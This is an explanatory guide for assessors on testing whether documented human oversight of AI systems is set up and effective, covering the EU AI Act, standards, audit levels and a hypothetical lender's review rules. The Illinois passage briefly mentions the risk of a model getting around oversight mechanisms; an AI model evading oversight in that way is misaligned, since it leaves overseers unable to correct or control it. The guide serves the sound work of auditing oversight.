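# How conformity assessors can test whether documented AI oversight is in place and working

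## What it means for AI oversight to be documented, in place and working

Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to score people, sort them and sometimes make decisions about them. Laws and standards increasingly require that somebody can monitor such a system, overrule it and stop it, and organisations respond by documenting how they do so. An assessor has to find out whether the documented arrangement has been set up, whether staff follow it, and whether it catches the system's mistakes. This work is part of conformity assessment, a field whose vocabulary began with the certification of manufactured goods and now also has to cover people overseeing AI systems.

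### Conformity assessment and who does it

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from two international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as showing whether a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. The assessment may well show that it does not. The requirements have to exist before the work starts, because an assessor can't assess anything against a general wish for "good oversight".

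The same standard classifies assessments by who performs them. A company that checks its own system is doing a first-party assessment, even if it hires an outside consultant to work under its control. A customer that checks a supplier is doing a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the system as a user. Certification is a third-party activity in which an independent body gives written assurance that the system meets the requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. In the EU, some laws reserve the job for a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for it. "Assessor" here covers all of these people because they run much the same tests, although they differ in how much they can see and how much they want to find.

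The provider develops the AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The EU's AI Act puts oversight duties on both, as *Beyond Automation* (2026) summarises. The Act's rules for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### What oversight consists of

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it, to reduce risk. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign people to the role and train them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count as oversight.

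An organisation builds oversight from several measures. In monitoring, a person watches the system's aggregate behaviour, for example whether the weekly refusal rate has jumped. In review before action, a person looks at a single output before it takes effect. An override is a human decision that replaces or reverses an output. Escalation passes a case or a warning to someone with more authority or expertise. Under *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, an escalation path should specify triggers, named parties and response times. A stop function halts the whole system. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, includes a "stop-the-line" authority that operators can use without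 fear of reprisal.

Auditors would call each of these a control, which is a procedure or mechanism meant to prevent or catch an error. Having a control in place does not mean it works. Gaube and colleagues write that a person needs the relevant information and the ability to notice and interpret it in order to monitor. To intervene, that person needs, among other things, authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. A reviewer who has all of these except permission to disagree can notice a problem but cannot intervene.

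### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system that scores 120,000 loan applications a year and attaches a confidence value to each proposed decision. Under the written procedure, every proposed refusal with confidence below 0.80 goes to one of six reviewers before the letter is sent. That should mean 30,000 reviews a year, a quarter of all applications. Reviewers may override the system. Suspected malfunctions go to a senior panel within 24 hours, and a duty manager can stop the system.

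An assessor can do some checking from these sentences alone. Thirty thousand reviews among six people is 5,000 each, or about 23 a day over 220 working days. That leaves roughly 18 minutes per case in a seven-hour day spent only on reviews. This may be enough time to read a loan file, but it won't be if two reviewers leave or if the same six people also answer customer complaints. The EDPS checklist therefore includes checks for a maximum workload per shift and for operators who do no other tasks while overseeing.

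The routing rule also keeps all proposed approvals, and refusals with confidence of 0.80 or above, from reaching the reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on appointing competent ones, though its experiment covered routing and did not test reviewers. The lender's rule relies on the model's confidence score to identify uncertain cases. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), automated systems often cannot reliably detect the limits of their own capabilities. If the lender's model misreads an applicant's income and proposes a refusal with confidence 0.93, the procedure allows the refusal letter to go out without human review.

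### Four questions

An assessor can ask four things about any oversight measure:

1. Has the organisation documented it?
2. Has the organisation built and staffed it?
3. Did it run as described throughout the period?
4. Does it catch errors?

People run these together constantly, and a yes to one leaves the next wide open.

It is fairly common for organisations to document oversight without giving staff the means to carry it out. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers had formal authority to override the classification. As the EDPS recounts, they also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so advisers in those offices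 could not use the authority they had on paper. The invented lender's oversight could fail in the same way, but less visibly. Its procedure might give 0.80 as the threshold while the software applies 0.70, or the duty manager on the late shift might have the authority to stop the system but no login.

A measure can also be in place, with capable people assigned to it, and still not work, so an assessor who only confirms that the reviewers exist can miss the failure. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) compared tax office income data with the income welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, but many processed notices without proper review, under internal targets that favoured volume over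 accuracy.

The gap between oversight being in place and oversight working is the hardest to see. All six of the lender's reviewers could open every file, read it, think about it and record a decision, all year, exactly as the procedure requires, and still agree with the model when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which this happened to very experienced radiologists. The share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong.

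An oversight measure can be in place and working without being documented. For example, a conscientious reviewer might check a few high-confidence refusals each week without being asked, and find mistakes in them. This check is worth having, but the lender cannot claim it as part of its documented oversight, and it ends when that reviewer changes jobs.

### Design, operation and detection

Financial auditors have long used a similar distinction. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's internal control over its financial reporting, the auditor tests both design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether a control would do its job if people with the necessary authority and competence ran it as described. Operating effectiveness is whether the control ran as described and whether the people running it had that authority and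 competence. For AI oversight, the period tested also matters, because a measure that worked in the week of the assessor's visit may have lapsed for the rest of the year. The PCAOB treats testing over a longer period as stronger evidence. It also accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations, meaning sampled cases in which it did not run as described.

Assessors can judge design effectiveness partly by reading the documentation. The gap in the lender's routing rule is visible before anyone opens the software, and the six reviewers cannot close it, however diligent they are. How serious the gap is depends on the measure's stated purpose. The design may be adequate if the aim is to catch doubtful refusals, but probably not if the aim is to catch wrongful refusals in general.

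Other frameworks make finer distinctions. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) separates designing, implementing and operating a control. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, which US agencies use for security and privacy, the assessor determines whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". These three criteria come close to the last three of the four questions.

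The outcome of human review of AI outputs has to be measured separately, even if the review process is sound and staff followed it as described. For a mechanical control, it is fairly safe to infer from a sound design and correct operation that the control worked. For example, a program that compares invoice amounts with order amounts and blocks any mismatch will block mismatches. Human review is different because "run as described" usually amounts to "a reviewer considered the case and decided", which can be true of a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten and of one who catches none. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, likewise treats the success rate of the review path as an assumption that must be stated openly unless somebody has measured it.

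The quantity is the detection rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the oversight catches. Where the oversight consists of case-by-case review, it has two factors:

detection rate = (share of wrong outputs that reach a reviewer) × (share of those that the reviewer catches)

If half of the lender's wrongful refusals had a confidence of 0.80 or more, reviewers who made no mistakes would still catch only the other half. They would catch no wrongful approvals, because those never enter the queue.

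Someone also has to define "wrong", which is difficult for loans. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so no later event can prove the refusal mistaken. The workable standard is whether the refusal followed from the lender's own policy and the facts in the file. People still have to judge whether each refusal meets that standard, and their judgments may be wrong. In the experiment behind *Beyond accuracy*, an output counted as correct if it agreed with labels assigned by human coders, and the paper acknowledges that some of those labels may be wrong.

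Override rates are a convenient but poor substitute for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers override 20 of 1,000 outputs, all with good reason, the override rate is 2%. The rate is the same whether the model made 20 errors and the reviewers caught them all, or it made 100 and they missed 80. A higher rate is not clearly better either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent correction does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and the EDPS regards a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm as not ready for use.

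### Why a record of review may prove little

The usual evidence for human review is a log entry with a name, a time and a decision, but such an entry can be created in several ways without any scrutiny.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting forms of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a lender's reviewer confirms a refusal for low income even though the applicant's payslips, open on the screen, contradict it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when nobody reports forty unusual refusals from the same postcode to the senior panel because no alert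 appeared. People can show this bias without being lazy or acting in bad faith. It also does not weaken much when the advice is skewed. In a study described by EU Policy Lab (2025), banking and personnel staff were just as likely to follow an AI system that had not been programmed for fairness as one that had.

Repetition adds to the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper is about AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps, but reviewing 23 loan files a day, most of them rightly refused, is repetitive in a somewhat similar way.

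Management can produce the same result more directly. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A matching algorithm (not a machine-learning model) flagged claims whose tests did not fit the diagnosis, and former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patient files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the description of its process. On ProPublica's account, each refusal had a doctor's sign-off, so an assessor who sampled only the sign-offs would have found no problem. Nothing in that account suggests the doctors trusted the algorithm too much. An assessor who attributes such a pattern to automation bias will recommend training when the workflow needs to change.

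Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements of this sort, in which the reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. *LAAF* distinguishes ceremonial from substantive review and reports repeated warnings in the literature that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output reads fluently. Neither paper measures how common this is. Kasneci and Kasneci present theirs as a perspective piece, and *LAAF* notes that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms took place under simulated conditions. The papers give an assessor good reason to question whether the reviews recorded in a log were substantive, but no basis for assuming that they weren't in any particular case.

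Review records are also better at showing that a file was not read than that it was read carefully. A recorded review time of 1.2 seconds is close to proof that nobody read the file, but a file left open for 18 minutes may have been read carefully or not at all. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking review times, override rates, escalation rates and the detection rate for seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among ordinary cases. Of these measures, only the detection rate directly shows whether reviewers catch mistakes, because only the seeded errors have a known answer.

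## What assessors may demand to see, and from whom

To test oversight at the hypothetical lender, an assessor needs the lender to provide the threshold actually set in the software, the decision logs and time with the six reviewers. But European law gives outside assessors most of their powers over a different company, the one that developed the system.

### What the AI Act asks of provider and deployer

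*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the amended AI Act, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. If the lender bought its system, the software rule that holds back low-confidence refusals might be a built-in measure, while the reviewers would be the lender's to supply. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

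1. understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
5. intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum uses.

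The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives an assessor some grounds for asking about results as well as abilities, but the Act sets no minimum detection rate.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, although regulated financial institutions keep theirs under financial services law. Six months of logs is too little for an assessor who wants to test a full year, so log retention is worth settling long before the visit.

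An assessor can compare the provider's instructions with the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe the oversight measures. Under Article 27, a deployer that scores people's creditworthiness must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including how it implements those measures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets the deployer refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it, so the assessor may need both assessments. If the instructions call for human review of every refusal but the lender's assessment describes review only of those below 0.80, the assessor can identify the discrepancy before reading any loan files.

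### Who checks a system before it goes on sale

Article 43 sets out who carries out the conformity assessment. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, access to public benefits and credit scoring. For most of these, the provider assesses itself under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, with no outsider involved. The provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. Credit scoring follows this route, so a lender that buys a system may be the first independent organisation to examine it closely. If the lender developed the system itself, it is both provider and deployer, and the law does not require anyone else to examine the system before launch.

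Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their provider may choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal) or relied on common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where standards are missing. Otherwise, a notified body has to assess the system under Annex VII. If police, migration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products already on sale, takes the notified body's place.

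AI systems in medical devices, lifts, toys and certain other regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the law for that product, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The European Union's amending regulation requires the assessment to cover the provider's quality management system too. If the product law lets a manufacturer assess itself on the basis of harmonised standards, it may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the high-risk requirements. The amending regulation also removed machinery from this group, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

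### What a notified body may demand

*Annex VII*, also in the Commission's edition, starts with the provider's application, which includes its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system. The notified body examines both. If the documentation is not enough, the body can require more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. This is probably the most useful power for oversight. If a provider submitted a screenshot to show that its override button works, the body could ask for a session in which people who have never seen the interface try to reverse an output.

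The body also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and as far as its task requires, by remote connection if necessary. To test a routing rule, an assessor could run test data with known answers through a system like the lender's and count the wrong refusals that never reach a reviewer because their confidence is 0.80 or more.

The body can get access to the model itself, including its parameters, only by making a reasoned request, and only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient. Trade secret and intellectual property law still apply. The restriction on access hardly limits a test of human oversight, since an assessor can learn almost nothing from a model's parameters about whether a tired reviewer will disagree with it.

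After certification, the body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the certified systems again. The provider must let the body into the premises where design, development and testing take place. It must also report planned changes that could affect compliance, and any other such changes it learns of. For regulated products, the amended Article 43 applies the Annex's points on quality management, data, further tests, model access and periodic audits, so assessors of these products have largely the same powers.

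None of this gives a notified body access to the deployer's offices. Annex VII names the places where people design, develop and test a system, and a lender's review team works elsewhere. The body can examine whether the interface shows a reviewer the right information and whether the override function works, and it may recruit people to try the system. Those checks help assess design effectiveness, but they cannot establish that a particular deployer staffed the role, that its managers tolerated disagreement or that its reviewers kept reading the files over time. Such an assessment could not have detected the discouraged overrides at Poland's employment service.

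### Who can reach the deployer

Market surveillance authorities can demand documents and data from deployers, inspect them without notice and enter their business premises, because the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation to deployers. They can also get full access to a provider's documentation and data sets, and to source code once other checks have proved insufficient. For a regulated lender's credit scoring, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The Act does not oblige any authority to inspect every deployer, and most will probably choose whom to inspect based on complaints, incidents or their own priorities.

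The European Commission's AI Office has its own inspection powers under the European Union's amending regulation. Its officials may enter an operator's premises, copy records, and ask staff for explanations and record their answers. The Office can also order the operator to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. It supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. But its exclusive competence covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. For example, a national authority still supervises a lender that buys its scoring system from an unrelated company.

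Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating the lender's refusals could get the review procedure this way, along with any review records that the Act requires the lender to keep.

Access to evidence held by anyone other than the provider depends on an agreement. The Act requires a provider to have written agreements on information and technical access with the companies that supply its models and components, and the 2026 amendments add fines for breaching that duty. The Act does not require a similar agreement with deployers, so a provider whose compliance case depends on its customers' reviewers would be wise to put a right of audit in the sales contract.

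The lender's own assessor has the opposite problem, because the lender can open its offices and personnel files, but the scoring software and the history of configuration changes may be on the provider's servers. The lender therefore has to secure access to that history, and permission to send test applications through the system, when it negotiates the purchase. The assessor should also agree with the lender's staff in advance to receive raw logs, not monthly summaries, and to speak to reviewers without their managers present. An internal auditor usually gets access more easily than an outsider, but may find it harder to report that the head of lending discourages overrides.

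### When the rules apply, and the unfinished standard

The duties of providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals cite late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities as reasons.

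A system already in use may stay exempt for longer. If the lender's system goes into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An assessor hired to check such a system against the Act should first establish when it went into service and what has changed since, because Article 14 may not apply.

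An assessor looking for a detailed European standard on human oversight will find only a draft, prEN 18229-3. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations writing it, originally planned to cover oversight in prEN 18229-1, and a project page of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia still describes that document as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. But when prEN 18229-1 went out for comment in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), its subtitle was "Logging". The German standards institute, DIN, published its edition of the oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with comments open in Germany until 7 October.

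The table of contents that DIN has published suggests that the draft would be useful to assessors. It lists clauses on reaction time, overload, oversight measures that the deployer carries out, and testing for automation bias. It also sets separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which many company procedures treat as one. But DIN says the draft is intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so even the finished version will probably be a better guide to the provider's part in oversight than to the deployer's.

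The oversight draft could become final without another vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if the comment round goes well, leaving the committee to deal with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. If the oversight draft takes this route, its first edition could contain weaknesses that commenters have already pointed out. The process for developing these standards has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, published a request for more openness from the Commission in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

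One harmonised standard for high-risk AI exists, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. A provider that follows the standard can presume that its management system meets the corresponding part of the Act, but gets no such presumption for Article 14. For biometric systems, the notified body therefore remains the practical route for now, unless the Commission adopts common specifications.

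Notified bodies are also at an early stage. Each needs a designation under the AI Act, limited to particular codes, and the list of codes entered the Act only in July 2026. In the meantime, bodies already designated under a product law may assess AI in those products if that earlier process confirmed their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists the bodies that member states have designated. The codes cover product laws, biometric uses and technologies such as text processing or generative AI, but not human factors, so a provider cannot tell from a designation whether the body knows how to test reviewers.

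### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many companies will offer an assessor a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Such a system is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections an organisation uses to run its AI work. The certificate shows that an outside body audited the system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. The certifier has to examine how the organisation puts the system into practice, not just its paperwork, and return at least once a year during a three-year cycle.

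An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not certify any individual AI system, and the standard does not set a detection rate for reviewers. The organisation decides which of the standard's listed controls apply to it and records its choices and reasons in a "statement of applicability". The lender could hold a valid certificate that covers the team developing its models but not the six people who review refusals. An assessor should therefore ask for the certificate's scope, the statement of applicability and the latest audit report. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so the certificate creates no presumption of conformity.

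ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds to the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems, chiefly on auditors' competence in AI and the time an audit must take. Following it makes a body's certificates more credible, but its auditors still assess the management system.

### Audits of frontier developers

Separate laws and proposals cover the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of these companies. From 2028, developers above a computing threshold and with annual revenue of more than $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds no equivalent duty in the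 California or New York laws.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework. That framework must cover, among other things, the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight mechanisms. The auditor's report must describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their role.

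The Illinois General Assembly's law gives auditors broad access to documents, covering all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The law gives no express right to interview staff or test a system, although it requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which questioning staff is routine. An auditor who cannot take copies away has to finish any re-performance on site, so the time allowed there limits what the audit can find. Auditors may also be scarce in the short term, when Latham & Watkins expect few firms to combine AI safety expertise, audit experience and the required independence.

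The Illinois law does not specify how deep the audit must go. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of audit depth with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the system from outside, company documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment |
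| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; partial access to the system's internals, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
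| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

For human oversight, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so they can establish that the company has documented its oversight but not that staff follow the documents. At AAL-2, they read escalation logs and release checklists, ask staff how they make decisions in practice, and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. An assessor of the lender would need roughly this access to answer the third question, whether oversight operated throughout the period. The fourth question, whether oversight catches errors, would remain open because the methods that Brundage and colleagues list for each level do not include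 measuring how many wrong outputs human reviewers catch.

The higher levels are mostly plans. In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to become so by the middle of the year. It said that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million for AAL-2, and several million a year for the top two levels. Few lenders would pay that to check six reviewers, and they shouldn't need to, because much of the expense comes from the difficulty of examining frontier models. The lender's assessor mainly needs logs, settings and conversations.

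Two of the paper's recommendations can be applied to smaller assessments with almost no extra work. First, each conclusion should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and configuration, and lapse when one of them changes materially. For the lender, a verdict reached with the threshold at 0.80 would lapse as soon as somebody lowered it to 0.70. Second, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate reason, as financial auditors already do. If the lender offers a monthly summary instead of the raw logs and cannot explain why, the assessor should report the refusal and not treat the summary as equivalent evidence.

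## Turning documents into claims that a test can prove false

The assessor's next job is to rewrite the lender's procedures, because some policy sentences are too vague for any test to prove false. One example is "appropriate oversight is ensured". If a reviewer confirms a wrongful refusal, the lender can reply that its oversight was appropriate to the risk and that nobody promised perfection. If no reviewer saw the file, the lender can reply that the case did not need one. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. In hindsight, an organisation can present whatever it did as the best possible option.

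The lender's review rule is much better, because a single low-confidence refusal sent without review would prove it false. But the lender would still satisfy the rule if the reviewer couldn't open the applicant's payslips, or if the software ignored the reviewer's decision.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) covers a related problem, how to audit whether AI systems keep working when conditions change. It argues that an auditor needs a specific claim before judging the evidence for it. The claim has to identify what is being assessed, the conditions and the criterion for passing. For example, it might be that an image classifier keeps a stated accuracy when the images contain a stated amount of noise. Passing this test does not show that the classifier will stay accurate in fog. Similarly, reviewers who catch errors on an ordinary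 day may miss them during a backlog, so a claim about reviewers should include their workload.

### The seven parts of a claim

A claim about human oversight needs seven parts. The table fills them in for the lender's review rule and its stop function.

| Part | Review of doubtful refusals | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model proposes a refusal with confidence below 0.80 | The senior panel confirms a malfunction, or the monitoring screen shows an alarm |
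| Person responsible | The reviewer, one of six, who takes the file from the queue | The duty manager on shift |
| Information shown | The application, its supporting documents, the proposed decision and the confidence value | The panel's message or the alarm, and the number of applications in progress |
| Time allowed | Before the letter leaves, with at most 23 files per reviewer per day | The last automated decision comes within 15 minutes of the order |
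| Authority | The reviewer may override without asking a manager | The duty manager may stop the system without asking the head of lending |
| Effect on the outcome | The letter follows the reviewer's decision | The system issues no more decisions, and open applications wait for staff |
| Record left | Name, times of opening and deciding, decision, and a reason even when the reviewer agrees | Who gave the order and why, its time, the time of the last decision, and who restarted the system |

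The lender's written procedure supplies only part of this. For the stop function, it covers just who may stop the system. When the assessor asked, the lender's managers supplied the missing entries (the lender and these answers are hypothetical). Assessors should not fill in the blanks themselves, because they would later have to judge a control they had helped design. If the managers can't fill in a blank either, the lender has not fully documented the measure.

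Writing out the parts can reveal problems before any testing starts. At 23 files a day each, the six reviewers can review only 360 files a year more than the expected 30,000, and about 16 days of sick leave among them would use up that margin. At an even pace over 220 seven-hour days, the system processes about 78 applications an hour. If stopping it takes the full 15 minutes allowed, roughly 20 more applicants could get a decision from a system that the lender already believes to be faulty.

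Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight covers much of the same ground, including signals, personnel, authority, decision rules, interventions and records. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two people formally held the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other. "HR and the hiring manager review the shortlist" has the same weakness, so the second part of a claim should let an assessor identify the one person responsible for each case.

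Authority and effect on the outcome are separate parts because a reviewer may be allowed to disagree even when disagreeing changes nothing. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the European Commission takes a similar line in its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under those guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. The requirement to record a reason for agreement follows a recommendation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Without a recorded reason, the only record of a confirmation may be a click.

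A testable claim can still be too weak. "A reviewer opens every file for at least one second" is easy to test, but a lender could satisfy it without its reviewers reading anything. The assessor therefore has to compare the finished claims with the law and with the purpose of the oversight. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) breaks Article 14 of the AI Act into 12 separate requirements, which the assessor can use as a checklist. The lender's two claims don't cover several of these requirements, such as whether reviewers understand the system's limitations, so those need their own claims.

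### Choosing a method

Different parts of a claim need different evidence. It usually makes sense to start with the easiest method that could prove a part false.

Inspection means looking at the thing itself, such as a software setting or a list of who has a login. It takes hours and can show what the threshold is today, but not what it was last March unless the software keeps a history of changes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), an audit protocol for AI agents, has the auditor record the configuration in use while the system runs, which may differ from the one in the manual.

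Interviews also take little effort, and they are better at disproving claims than at confirming them. If even one reviewer explains that overrides need a manager's approval, the claim that reviewers can override on their own authority is probably false. If all six say they are free to override, they may be describing the procedure and not their habits. An assessor can partly address this by spending a day beside a reviewer to see whether the payslips open and whether anyone looks at them, though people tend to work more carefully when watched.

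The assessor can learn about the rest of the year by sampling past records. Re-performing the reviews takes most of the time, with 50 reviews at 18 minutes a file taking 15 hours. The sample should include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the model, because a reviewer who approves everything leaves no overrides to examine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise recommends auditing a sample of such cases for rubber-stamping.

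Records can't show how the system would handle a situation that never arose. To test this, the assessor can send a probe, such as a fictitious application that should score below 0.80, and follow it from the queue to the letter. A probe tests the whole route at once, but only on the day it runs, and somebody has to keep the fictitious applicant out of the lender's real accounts. Fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose, suits a stop function that nobody needed during the year, but it carries the greatest risk of disruption. Running it on a copy of the system removes most of that risk but gives weaker evidence about the live system.

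Seeded errors measure the detection rate, but they take a lot of work to prepare because somebody must first establish the right answer for each file. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing people's and AI systems' judgment in science, describes steps that also suit loan files: working out the answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and then introducing a single known error. Because the file has only one error, the assessor knows exactly what the reviewer should have noticed.

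An assessor will usually combine several methods, and the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* applies this principle by giving an opinion the lowest grade of any record the opinion relies on. If the lender's assessor samples a hundred files but takes a manager's word that the list of files was complete, the conclusion is no stronger than the manager's statement.

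### Checklists or experiments

Langer and colleagues place methods for testing oversight on a scale from checklists to experiments. Checklists cost far less, so assessors will be tempted to use nothing else. A checklist based on Article 14 might ask whether overseers have learned about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. An organisation could tick all three boxes even if its reviewers catch no errors. In an experiment, researchers have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they detect and correct its errors. This measures whether oversight is effective, which is the law's aim, but it requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not apply in other settings. An assessor may also have to repeat the experiment after a software update or a change of staff.

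They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. But a lender with good paperwork would get a clear result, so nobody would test its reviewers.

An assessor should decide whether to test human reviewers by asking how much depends on them catching errors. A lender's reliance on its reviewers to stop wrongful refusals is reason enough to test them, even if the checklist looks complete.

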